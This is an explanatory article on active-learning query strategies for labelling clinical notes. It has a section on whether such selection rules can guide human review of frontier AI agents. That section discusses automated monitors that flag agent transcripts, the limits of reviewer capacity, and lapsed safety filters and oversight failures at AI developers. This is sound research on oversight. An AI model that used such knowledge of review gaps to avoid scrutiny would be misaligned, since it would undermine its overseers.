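# Active learning with scarce clinician labels, and which of its selection rules carry over to the oversight of frontier AI models

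## What is being labelled, and why are expert judgements scarce?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels than random selection would need. Most systems that classify or extract information learn from labelled examples, and the simplest way to get these is to pick examples at random and label as many as the budget allows. In active learning, a person labels a few examples, a model trains on them, and its outputs on the remaining examples help decide which ones the person labels next.

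Researchers have tried active learning on clinical notes for more than a decade, because the labeller is often a nurse or doctor whose time is scarce. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now face what looks like a similar shortage, with a few people having to check a very large amount of model output. Whether selection rules developed on clinical notes can also guide what those people check depends a good deal on what their judgements are for.

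### Marking up a clinical note

A clinical note is the free text that hospital staff write about a patient, such as a discharge summary or a progress note. Named-entity recognition is the task of marking the spans of text that name things of given types. The standard clinical version comes from a 2010 competition run by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research programme, in which software had to find every problem, treatment and test in a set of hospital notes. Take an invented note:

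> Chest pain overnight. ECG normal. Started aspirin. No fever.

"Chest pain" and "fever" are problems, "ECG" (a heart tracing) is a test, and "aspirin" is a treatment. Software usually tags each word B if it begins an entity, I if it continues one, or O if it is outside any entity.

| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| Chest | B-problem |
| pain | I-problem |
| overnight | O |
| ECG | B-test |
| normal | O |
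| Started | O |
| aspirin | B-treatment |
| No | O |
| fever | B-problem |

The B tag is needed only when two entities of the same type are next to each other. Doctors in a hurry write "given aspirin heparin", and without a B on "heparin" the two drugs would merge into one entity.

"Fever" counts as a problem here even though the patient has none. The i2b2 scheme handles this by adding a further label to each problem. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists the options as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or not associated with the patient. So even a four-line note requires quite a few decisions, and real notes are much longer. The 2010 data comprised 394 training reports, 477 test reports and 877 unannotated reports. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports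 that, in the portion still available to researchers, 170 training notes contain 16,523 marked entities, or about 97 per note.

Three numbers describe how well a model does this. Precision is the share of the model's marked entities that are right. Recall is the share of the true entities that the model found. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

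Suppose a model marks "pain", "ECG" and "aspirin" in the note above and misses "fever". Under strict scoring "pain" is wrong, because the entity is "chest pain". Two of the model's three marks are correct, so precision is 0.67. It found two of the four entities, so recall is 0.50. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.57. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average when precision and recall differ. For example, a model that marks only one entity in ten but is always right has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F-measure is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

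### Why a crowd cannot simply take over

Projects outside medicine can buy labels from online workers for a few cents a task. Projects that use hospital text mostly can't, and privacy is the hardest barrier. Much of this research depends on MIMIC, a collection of patient records from a Boston hospital, which the archive PhysioNet distributes. Users must complete training in the protection of research subjects and promise not to share their access. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) also tells researchers who use an outside AI service to verify that the service keeps no data and lets none of its staff look at the text.

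Labelling requires expertise less often than people in the field sometimes suggest. Some tasks plainly need it. For *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, published in August 2026, a psychiatrist with 20 years of experience and a language-processing researcher read patients' charts and decided which sentences described a relapse, a remission or an admission. Marking drug names is easier. In *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*, Zhai, Lingren and colleagues (2013) had online workers mark medication names in clinical trial announcements, and the workers' marks agreed with a conventionally built reference set at an F-measure of 0.87. Agreement was lower, at 0.73, for broader medication types such as "antibiotics".

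Those results depended on quality controls. Workers had to pass a quiz and get four practice items right, a fifth of the items they then saw were hidden checks, and five people judged every passage. The announcements were also public documents with no patient information. The reference annotators were college graduates, so the study compares a crowd with trained laypeople rather than with doctors. An i2b2 exercise on medication details had a similar result. According to *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities*, teams drawn from the research community agreed with one another about as well as teams of experts did. Without privacy restrictions, non-clinicians could probably do a fair amount of simple entity marking.

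The shortage of people is severe for harder judgements. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) wanted doctors to read 300 intensive-care notes and judge whether each note's writer thought the patient was improving or deteriorating. They recruited fifteen clinicians over two years, but ten quit because of the access training and the work itself. The remaining five took eight weeks each on average, and the whole exercise lasted about 15 months. It was meant as a pilot but became the final dataset. All five clinicians agreed on only 32 of the 300 notes.

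The remaining obstacle is money, and language models can now label some data more cheaply than clinicians. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.018 a report to have a language model label radiology reports. They calculated that this costs less than hiring any expert who earns more than $0.64 to $1.50 an hour, which every doctor does. But models trained on the human labels were more accurate, so clinicians' labels keep some value that the cheaper ones lack.

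### The loop

Pool-based active learning is an attempt to spend those hours well. The pool is the store of unlabelled text, and the 877 unannotated i2b2 reports are the sort of thing that could serve as one. The procedure runs like this:

1. An annotator labels a small seed set, say 50 sentences drawn at random, since no model exists yet to rank anything.
2. The team trains a model on the seed set.
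3. The model tags every sentence in the pool, and a query strategy, the rule that decides what the expert labels next, turns the results into a ranking. The commonest strategy, uncertainty sampling, puts at the top the sentences on which the model is least sure.
4. The annotator labels the top of the list, perhaps 20 sentences.
5. The team adds these to the training set, retrains the model and ranks the pool again.
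6. The loop ends when the annotation budget runs out, or when the F-measure on a separate test set stops rising.

If the seed sentences mention "chest pain" many times, the model will tag the phrase with near certainty, and one more example will improve it little. "SOB", a common abbreviation for shortness of breath, may not appear in them at all. The model then splits its probability among several tags, so a sentence containing "SOB" moves to the top of the queue for the annotator to label. *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* describes the first tool to use this loop to mark clinical entities, which its developers tried out with two nurses in 2017.

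In a current example from Moscow, *Pre-AF 13*, Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues (2026) set out to predict atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, from 80,576 hospital records of 45,000 patients. This required turning discharge reports into 73 features. Hand-written rules could extract features such as age, weight and high blood pressure, though the more complex rules took 8 to 15 rounds of revision. Drug names, signs of a thickened left ventricle and mentions of diseased peripheral arteries were worded in too many ways for rules, so the team trained entity-recognition models and used uncertainty to choose what the physicians would label. They had ruled out crowdsourcing because the records were sensitive and the annotation required highly trained physicians.

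The models did well, with F-measures of 0.97 for drug names (after a check against a drug dictionary), 0.98 for the thickened ventricle and 0.92 for the arteries. It is hard to tell how much active learning contributed. Shakhmatova and colleagues call it essential, but they trained no comparison model on randomly chosen notes and don't report how many notes physicians labelled in the active-learning loop. They did compare starting models, and the one already trained on Russian biomedical text scored 0.95 on drug names, against 0.93 and 0.91 for two general ones.

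### The people who check frontier models

Oversight of an AI system covers any human judgement used to train, check or measure it. At a frontier developer, contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Staff read transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to edit files, run code or move money. Auditors sample past output and look for failures.

Raters are not especially scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges in eleven months. The bottleneck comes later, when somebody has to read what an agent did and decide whether it was acceptable. Developers use a monitor, an automated system that scores outputs or actions, to flag some of them for these reviewers. OpenAI ran one over tens of millions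 of internal coding sessions in five months, and about 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in ten thousand, went on to its safety and security teams, IT Brief UK reported in March 2026. At Anthropic, about 50 agent transcripts a week reach manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document.

Reading transcripts takes skill as well as time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When the monitor flags a possible breach, a reviewer must decide whether the agent's call was defensible or discriminatory, which only someone who knows the field can do. The stakes of each transcript are also rising. The paper reports that the share of agents' tools that take actions directly rose from 27% to 65% between November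 2024 and February 2026.

There are signs that the shortage is already causing problems. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks in 2026, and that when most restarted, some stayed shut until a person could review them. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress concerns incidents during the company's evaluations of its models. The earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began going through its evaluation transcripts only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

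Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on such reading, because it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who can monitor their operation and detect and address anomalies. The requirement applies to a frontier model when someone builds it into a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks when a duty of this kind becomes impossible to meet. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one takes, and C the reviewer time available. Real review is possible only while

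V × L ≤ C

If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and reviewer capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. With the load growing 30% a year and staffing otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years.

This argument is theoretical and isn't based on measured growth rates. Naito applies it only to institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals, and excludes a hospital whose fixed staff control their own caseload. An AI developer seems to fall between the two, because it decides how many agents to run internally but not how much its customers ask of its models. Still, if staff can read only 50 transcripts a week and the number of transcripts keeps growing, the share they read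 will keep shrinking, and the choice of which 50 they read will matter more.

### Training, catching and measuring

Which 50 they should get depends on how the judgements will be used. One use is to train a model, as the Moscow physicians' labels did. The ratings of Anthropic's contractors also do this when they are used to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score another model's outputs. In training, a judgement matters for how much it improves later outputs, and the item judged doesn't matter in itself.

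A judgement can also catch a bad output before it does damage, in which case the individual item is what matters. Weng and colleagues' hospital keeps a list of alert words, such as "pneumothorax", that trigger highlighting or a pager message when they occur in a radiology report. Software that misses the "no" in "no pneumothorax" raises false alarms, which can make up as much as 40% of the highlighted terms. A clinician catches a false alarm by reading the sentence and dismissing the alert. Anthropic's staff did similar work on the contractor exchanges after the company found that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on them. A model searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Staff read all 62 that remained after excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers.

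A judgement can also help measure how often a model fails. Shakhmatova and colleagues switched active learning off when they built their test set of 100 records, because records picked for their difficulty would have biased the scores. Besides the 62, Anthropic's staff read 30 transcripts drawn at random from the 378 that the deliberate attempts had produced. Each transcript had a known chance of selection, so the sample supports a loose inference about the ones left unread. A clean result on all 30 would still be compatible with a problem in about 9% of the group.

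The uses conflict when one set of labels has to serve more than one of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are hard, and a model gets 40 of the hard notes and 9 of the other 900 wrong, for a true error rate of 4.9%. A clinician who has time to label 100 notes and chooses the hard ones will catch 40 of the 49 errors and produce useful training data, but anyone who estimates the overall error rate from those labels will get 40%. A random sample of 100 notes would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate but catch only about five errors.

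## How does each query strategy choose the next item?

A query strategy can score an item by one model's probabilities, by disagreement among several models, or by the item's position relative to the rest of the pool. Kohl, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping Review of Active Learning Strategies and their Evaluation Environments*, found 106 strategies for entity recognition in 62 papers. Of these, 60 rely on feedback from the model, 14 use only the layout of the pool, and 32 combine the two. Most of the 106 are variations on a handful of formulas, because strategies that differ only in how they add up word scores are counted separately.

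### Uncertainty in a single model

Lewis and Gale (1994) introduced uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to train a classifier to find news headlines on rare subjects, such as Burma. If one headline in 1,000 is on the subject, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none, which leaves the classifier with no examples of it to learn from. They therefore labeled the headlines whose probability of being on the subject, as estimated by the current classifier, was closest to 0.5. In each round they took two from just above 0.5 and two from just below, so that exact duplicates would normally fill no more than half the batch.

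Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with random selection and with relevance sampling, which labels the items most likely to be on the subject. With three starting examples and 996 added ones, uncertainty sampling reached an average F-measure of 0.65 on the Burma headlines, and relevance sampling reached 0.20. Relevance sampling tends to pick redundant examples, and it works less well as the classifier improves. Random selection usually needed 100,000 headlines or more to match uncertainty sampling with under 1,000, and in some cases 500 times as many. Part of that gap comes from a weak classifier that made poor use of large training sets, as Lewis and Gale acknowledged. It scored only 0.46 on Burma when trained on all 319,463 headlines.

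A headline is either on the subject or not, so uncertainty about it can only mean a probability near 0.5. In tagging, the i2b2 scheme's seven tags (a B and an I for each of three types, plus O) give a 12-word sentence 7¹², or about 14 billion, conceivable labellings. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, collected the main ways of turning the probabilities of whole labellings into one score. In what follows, P(y) is the probability that the model gives to labelling y of a sentence, and y₁ and y₂ are the most likely and second most likely labellings.

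| Strategy | Formula | Which sentences go first |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − P(y₁) | Those where even the best guess is improbable |
| Margin | P(y₁) − P(y₂), smallest first | Those where two labellings are close rivals |
| Sequence entropy | −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), over all labellings | Those where the model spreads its probability most widely |
| N-best sequence entropy | The same sum over the N likeliest labellings, rescaled to add up to 1 | As for entropy, but ignoring the unlikely labellings |

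These strategies can choose different sentences. Suppose sentence A is "Given aspirin heparin", and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to it naming two drugs, 0.45 to it naming one, and 0.05 to a third labelling. Sentence B is "SOB overnight", which contains an abbreviation that wasn't in the model's training data. The model gives 0.40 to "SOB" being a problem, and 0.20 each to a test, a treatment and no entity.

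| Score | Sentence A | Sentence B | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| Sequence entropy (bits) | 1.23 | 1.92 | B |
| N-best entropy, N = 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | A |
| N-best entropy, N = 3 | 1.23 | 1.50 | B |

Labeling sentence A resolves one close call about where one drug name ends and the next begins, while labeling sentence B teaches the model a new term. Which label is worth more depends on how many sentences in the pool present the same problem, and none of these formulas includes that number.

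N-best entropy was a shortcut used when nobody could sum over billions of labellings, and the choice of N can change the result, as it does here. When N = 2, the score after rescaling depends on the ratio of the top two probabilities, while the margin depends on their difference. The two methods can therefore rank sentences differently when both of the top labellings are improbable, so Settles and Craven are not quite right to describe them as equivalent.

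### Disagreement in a committee

A single classifier tends to underestimate its uncertainty, a weakness Lewis and Gale acknowledged in their own method. Query-by-committee trains several models and looks for items on which they disagree. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) develops the theory using a guessing game. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and a learner guesses numbers and is told whether each is too high or too low. The version space is the set of answers that fit everything the learner has heard so far. If 0.2 was too low and 0.6 too high, it is the range between them. Asking about 0.9 would then teach the learner nothing, while asking about 0.4 would halve the version space and give one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. After n random questions, the average error is roughly proportional to 1/n, whereas with halving questions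 it shrinks exponentially.

For most real models, nobody can calculate the halfway point. Seung and colleagues therefore draw an even number of models at random from the version space and ask about an input that splits them evenly between yes and no. The larger the committee, the closer each answer comes to providing a full bit of information. In their second test case, a simple classifier called a perceptron, a committee of two did barely better than random selection at first, and its advantage appeared only as labels accumulated.

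Settles and Craven adapted the idea to tagging with committees of three, training each member on its own random resample of the labelled sentences. They measured disagreement in two ways. For a single word, let V(m) be how many of the C members assign tag m, let P_c(m) be the probability that member c assigns to tag m, and let P̄(m) be the average of P_c(m) across the committee.

Vote entropy = −Σₘ (V(m)/C) log₂ (V(m)/C)

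Kullback–Leibler divergence = (1/C) Σ_c Σₘ P_c(m) log₂ (P_c(m) / P̄(m))

Vote entropy is zero when every committee member chooses the same tag and highest when the votes split evenly. The divergence is the average distance between each member's probabilities and the committee's. A sentence's score is the sum or average of either measure over its words.

The abbreviation "MS" can mean morphine sulfate, a treatment, or multiple sclerosis, a problem. Suppose the labelled notes contain both meanings, and two members of a committee of four tag a new "MS" as a treatment while the other two tag it as a problem. Vote entropy at that word is 1 bit, so the sentence moves up the queue for the annotator to label. Vote entropy doesn't measure how confident each member is. If two members put the chance of "treatment" at 0.51 and two at 0.49, vote entropy is the same as it would be at 0.95 and 0.05. The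 divergence, however, is about 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

Suppose that all the labelled notes come from a surgical ward, where "MS" always meant morphine, and that the pool contains a neurology note saying "MS stable". "MS" means morphine in every resample of the surgical notes, so all four members confidently tag it as a treatment. Vote entropy is zero and the divergence is close to zero, so the sentence goes to the bottom of the queue even though the tag is wrong. Least confidence would also miss it, because the model is confident in the wrong tag.

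The theory doesn't cover this case, because Seung and colleagues assume that some model of the chosen type can reproduce the teacher's answers perfectly. A model that sees only the word itself can't tell the two meanings apart. A model that also sees the neighbouring words could learn to read "MS" as multiple sclerosis in neurology notes and still fit the surgical labels. That model belongs to the version space, but training on resamples of the surgical notes is unlikely to produce it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) says a committee should consist of models from different areas of the version space, and resampling doesn't guarantee that.

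Adding members probably helps little if they all learn from the same labels. In *Deep active learning for classifying cancer pathology reports*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained 24 neural networks to sort the reports. In *Deep Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, Shen, Yun and colleagues (2017) made a committee of 100 from one network by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. They scored each word by the share of passes that disagreed with the most popular tag. This avoids training 100 models, but the 100 members have nearly everything in common. The neurology sentence is more likely to reach the annotator by chance, or because it looks unlike the notes already labelled.

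### Outliers and typical sentences

Uncertainty sampling and committees also waste labels on oddities. A line of garbled text from a faxed form may leave a model completely unsure, but its label would teach the model little about any other sentence. Settles and Craven proposed to weight each sentence's entropy by how typical the sentence is:

Information density = sequence entropy × (average similarity to the sentences in the pool)^β

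They turn each sentence into a single vector by adding up the features of its words. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of their vectors, which here runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for the same direction. The exponent β sets how much typicality counts, and they used 1. If the garbled line has an entropy of 3 bits and an average similarity of 0.05, it scores 0.15. "SOB overnight", with 1.92 bits and a similarity of, say, 0.3, scores 0.58, so it is chosen first.

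The number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size, but a team needs to make them only once because they don't depend on the model. This took Settles and Craven less than two hours on their slowest dataset. A more serious problem is that rare items lose priority along with garbled ones. *k-Volume* (2026), which proposes a way of combining density and diversity, lists missing underrepresented labels as a weakness of density strategies. Information density would push the neurology note even further down the ranking if most of the pool came from surgery.

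### Which strategies did best in 2008

Settles and Craven tested fifteen strategies against two baselines, random selection and choosing the longest sentences. Their eight datasets covered newswire, biomedical abstracts, the headers and references of research papers, and email signatures, but no hospital notes. Each run started with five labelled examples and added up to 150 more in batches of five. They scored each strategy by the area under its learning curve, which plots the F-measure against the number of labels, so a model that was perfect throughout would score 150.

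| Strategy | Average area over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Information density | 92.2 |
| Least confidence | 91.6 |
| Sequence vote entropy (committee) | 91.6 |
| Sequence entropy | 91.4 |
| Token entropy, summed over words | 90.7 |
| N-best sequence entropy | 90.6 |
| Expected gradient length | 90.0 |
| Sequence divergence (committee) | 89.4 |
| Margin | 87.9 |
| Longest sentences | 83.9 |
| Random selection | 83.1 |
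| Vote entropy, averaged over words | 78.2 |
| Token entropy, averaged over words | 78.0 |

No strategy scored best on every dataset. Information density had the highest average, but its lead over least confidence was small and came largely from the biomedical text. On one set of gene mentions, it scored 59.1, against 56.0 for sequence entropy and 34.6 for random selection. On the bibliographic references, it scored 88.7, slightly below random selection's 90.0.

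The best committee method only tied with least confidence, and it was slower. Scoring tens of thousands of sentences with one model took under a minute, while retraining a committee took three to four minutes per batch. Sequence vote entropy is the entropy of the committee's averaged probabilities over whole labellings. It equals the members' average entropy plus their average divergence, so it rises both when members disagree and when each is unsure on its own. Divergence measures only disagreement, which probably explains why it performed worse.

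Expected gradient length estimates how much labelling a sentence would change the model's parameters, averaged over the sentence's likely labellings. It took eight to ten minutes per batch, and Settles and Craven concluded that it probably wasn't worth the time.

### Long sentences and ordinary words

The strategies at the bottom of the table average their scores over the words of a sentence, because the other scores favour long sentences. Suppose a model is 98% confident about every word, independently of the others. The best labelling of an n-word sentence then has probability 0.98ⁿ. Least confidence therefore gives a 12-word sentence a score of 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and a 27-word sentence a score of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. The longer sentence scores almost twice as high, although the model is equally confident about every word in both.

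Those lengths are realistic. In the trial with two nurses in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, randomly selected sentences averaged 11 to 12 words, and sentences selected by active learning averaged 27.

Shen and colleagues saw the same bias in their own experiments and corrected it by averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities:

Normalised score = (1/n) Σ log P(tag of word i, given the sentence and the earlier tags), lowest first

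Both sentences in the example now tie at log 0.98. Settles and Craven thought this kind of correction was a mistake, because a long sentence may contain more information. Their averaged strategies sometimes picked short sentences with few or no entities. On newswire, averaged token entropy scored 38.9, compared with 78.8 for random selection.

Much of this disagreement is about how to measure labelling effort. Settles and Craven counted a 27-word sentence and a three-word sentence as one label each, which favours any strategy that picks long sentences. Shen and colleagues counted words instead. Still, length can't explain all of the 2008 results, since the baseline that always picked the longest sentences barely beat random selection.

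Sapcı, Kemik and colleagues (2021), in *Focusing on potential named entities during active label acquisition*, counted both the sentences and the words labelled, though neither count is the same as an annotator's time. With 4% of the newswire sentences labelled, averaging reached an F-measure of 0.64, against 0.78 for summing and 0.77 for random selection. On biomedical abstracts, averaging sometimes needed the fewest labelled words to reach a given F-measure.

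A second problem is that most words aren't part of any entity. In the three datasets that Sapcı and colleagues used, entity words made up between 8% and 17% of the text, and small uncertainties about the other words can outweigh a large uncertainty about a drug name. In three sentences invented as an example, each unknown drug has an uncertainty of 0.6 and every other word has 0.1.

| Sentence | Sum | Average | Most uncertain word | Sum over entity words only |
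|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words, one unknown drug | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 words, two unknown drugs | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 27 words, no entities | 2.7 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |

Summing the uncertainty of each word ranks the sentence with no entities first. Averaging it ranks the two-word sentence first, though the 12-word one would teach the model two drugs. Using only the most uncertain word gives the two-word and 12-word sentences the same score. *LTP* (2020) takes roughly this last approach, ranking sentences by the lowest word probability in the model's most likely labelling. It reports better results than traditional uncertainty scores on several Chinese and English datasets.

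Only the last column puts the 12-word sentence first, but computing it requires knowing which words are entities before anyone has labelled them. Sapcı and colleagues guess by taking each word's vector from a pre-trained language model, compressing the vectors to two dimensions and grouping them into clusters. They expect the largest cluster to contain the ordinary words, so they treat every word outside it as a likely entity, along with the 1% of words that fit their clusters worst.

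Before any labelling, the guess included 92% of the entity words in newswire, but only 21% of the words it picked out were entities. It still helped on newswire, where summing over likely entities reached an F-measure of 0.865 with about 2,400 fewer labelled words than summing over all words. On abstracts about chemicals and diseases, it reached 0.80 with more than 800 fewer labelled words. Summing over likely entities made no clear difference on a dataset with only disease names.

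Another version also multiplies the score by the square root of how common the sentence's length is in the dataset, which lowers the priority of very short and very long sentences. In the comparison that counted words, this version did better still.

### Choosing a whole batch

Annotators usually label several items before the model retrains, and the five most uncertain sentences in a pool may be near copies of one another. Diversity sampling avoids this by choosing items that differ. The core-set approach, from *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), treats the task as finding a small set of items that can stand in for the whole pool. A simple version picks one item at a time:

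Next item = the unlabelled x for which min d(x, s) is largest, where s runs over the items already chosen or labelled

Here d is the distance between two items' vectors. Suppose the items are points on a line, with labelled points at 0 and 10 and unlabelled points at 1, 5, 12 and 20. The unlabelled points' distances to the nearest label are 1, 5, 2 and 10, so the rule picks the point at 20 first and then the point at 5. The rule doesn't use the model's confidence, so it could find the neurology note that the committee missed, if neurology notes lie far from surgical ones. It would be just as likely to pick the garbled fax. Information density instead assumes that isolated items aren't worth labelling.

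Selecting for diversity alone has a mixed record. De Angeli and colleagues tried 11 strategies, and only the diversity-based ones failed to beat random selection. These favoured reports far from the centre of every known class. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which searches for groups of inputs on which a language model makes systematic errors, compared three uncertainty strategies with three diversity strategies, including a core-set method. On the group it tested, the uncertainty strategies reached higher accuracy with fewer labels.

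BADGE, short for Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings, combines the two. Ash (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, starts from the gradient, the direction and size of the change that one labelled example would make to a model. Nobody knows the label yet, so BADGE pretends that the model's top guess is correct. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) writes the resulting vector as one block per class:

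gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i = ŷ]) × h

pᵢ is the probability of class i, ŷ is the top guess, the bracket equals 1 when i is ŷ and 0 otherwise, and h is the network's internal vector for the item. With two classes and h of length 1, the gradient has length 0.14 for an item with class probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and 0.64 for one with 0.55 and 0.45. More uncertain items have longer gradients, and the direction of the gradient depends on the item's features.

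BADGE then draws the batch with k-means++, which picks items one by one and favours those far from the ones already picked. Two near copies have almost the same vector, so once one is picked, the other is unlikely to be. Confident items have short vectors, which lie close together near zero, so few of them are picked. According to *STENCIL* (2024), BADGE is a common choice for selecting batches. However, BADGE does not help find the neurology sentence, because a model that confidently misreads "MS" also produces a short gradient vector.

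### CAUSE, a method built for clinical notes

The annotation tool that the two nurses tried used a simpler combination, the Clustering And Uncertainty Sampling Engine, or CAUSE. *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* describes it as follows:

1. A topic model reads 826 clinical documents and finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It then describes each sentence by how strongly it belongs to each topic.
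2. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar topics. This happens once, before any labelling.
3. The current tagging model gives every unlabelled sentence a least-confidence score, and each cluster gets the average score of its sentences.
4. CAUSE takes the five clusters with the highest averages and picks the most uncertain sentence from each.
5. The annotator labels these five sentences, the model retrains, and the process returns to step 3.

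The first batch is random. The tool lets the annotator keep working through the old ranking while the model retrains, so without clustering, a nurse might label the same drug several times before the ranking was updated.

One cluster in the study contained similarly worded prescriptions for Dulcolax, Amaryl, nortriptyline and metformin. CAUSE chose the Dulcolax sentence. Once the model has learned that Dulcolax is a treatment, it can recognise the other three from shared context such as "mg" and "p.o." (by mouth).

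The developers also tried ranking clusters by their single most uncertain sentence, and at random, but ranking by average uncertainty worked best in their simulations. Suppose one cluster has uncertainty scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, a second has 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a third has 0.45 and 0.43. The averages are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.44. With room for two sentences, CAUSE takes the 0.6 from the first cluster and the 0.45 from the third. It leaves out the 0.9, the most uncertain sentence in the pool, on the reasoning that a label is more useful when the model is also uncertain about similar sentences.

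CAUSE's selections depend heavily on its clusters, but the developers didn't tune the number of topics or check the clusters' quality. Like least confidence, CAUSE is biased towards long sentences. It also doesn't account for how long a sentence takes to label, though the developers planned to add an estimate of annotation time. The balance between uncertainty and diversity is fixed in advance. *RELEAP* (2025) selects patients' records rather than sentences, and uses a learning agent to adjust the weights given to entropy, diversity and the disagreement of a seven-model committee as labelling goes on.

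Clustering might give the neurology notes a better chance of being chosen, since their unfamiliar terms would raise their cluster's average uncertainty. But CAUSE would then take the most uncertain sentence in that cluster, so "MS stable", which the model confidently misreads, would be one of the last it picked.

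## Do these strategies save clinicians' time?

Most of the evidence that active learning saves labour comes from simulations. Researchers take a dataset that experts have already labelled in full, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the query strategy picks its sentence. This requires no clinician, so they can repeat an experiment a hundred times with different starting sentences. But revealing a stored label doesn't show how long a clinician would take to produce it, so researchers have to choose another measure of effort. Most count sentences or words, and a few count corrections. The measure they choose can change which strategy performs best.

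### Sentences, words and edits

In *A study of active learning methods for named entity recognition in clinical text*, Chen, Lasko and colleagues (2015) simulated several kinds of strategy on clinical notes. Uncertainty sampling looked the most promising, whether they counted sentences or words.

An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that this carries over to time. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012), in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, wanted to know whether to add active learning to the annotation software at MITRE, the US research organisation where they worked. They repeated Settles and Craven's experiments on two news datasets and on a set of medical records with the identifying details marked. They ran each strategy 100 times and continued to 2,500 sentences, whereas Settles and Craven had stopped at about 150.

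Active learning beat random selection by a wide margin when annotation was measured in sentences, but by less when it was measured in words, because nearly all the strategies favoured long sentences. Least confidence had no visible advantage until the annotator would have labelled several thousand words.

Clancy and colleagues then counted the edits needed to correct the current model's tags. Annotators often work this way, and the practice is called pre-tagging or pre-annotation. An edit is one correction, such as moving the edge of an entity, changing its type, deleting it or adding a missing one. By this count, least confidence did worse than random selection, and margin did about the same.

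This makes sense because a strategy that selects sentences the model is uncertain about tends to pick the ones it has tagged badly. If the model has tagged "aspirin heparin" as a single drug, the annotator must shorten one entity and add another, whereas a correctly tagged sentence needs no edits.

The annotator still has to read that sentence, though. Counting edits treats easy sentences as if they took no time, which is probably unfair to active learning, while counting words ignores the work of correcting. Clancy and colleagues did have evidence for preferring edits. When they timed eight colleagues correcting pre-tagged news stories, the number of edits predicted the time better than the number of words did, and the number of words predicted it better than assuming that every passage takes the same time.

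But the simulation used the fewest edits that would fix the tags, and people sometimes make more. One of the eight complained that a stray mouse click could create or change an entity, and that fixing this could be harder than labelling from scratch.

Liu and Wong (2024) also counted edits when they simulated labelling on three medication datasets in *Utilizing active learning strategies in machine-assisted annotation for clinical named entity recognition*. Diversity sampling needed the fewest edits to reach a performance target of 98%, but only strategies that used uncertainty reached 99%. This fits the MITRE result. Uncertain sentences take more correcting, and they seem to be worth the extra work mainly at the end, when the remaining errors are in unusual wordings that a varied sample rarely contains. A hospital that needs only 98% might do better without uncertainty sampling.

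### Finding every mention, and knowing when to stop

Simulated savings can be much larger when the entities are rare and the goal is to find all of them. In *Accelerating the annotation of sparse named entities by dynamic sentence selection*, Tsuruoka, Tsujii and Ananiadou (2008) wanted a complete set of labels for one type of entity, which other researchers could use with any model. Ordinary active learning doesn't provide this, because it labels only part of the text, and which part it labels depends on one particular model.

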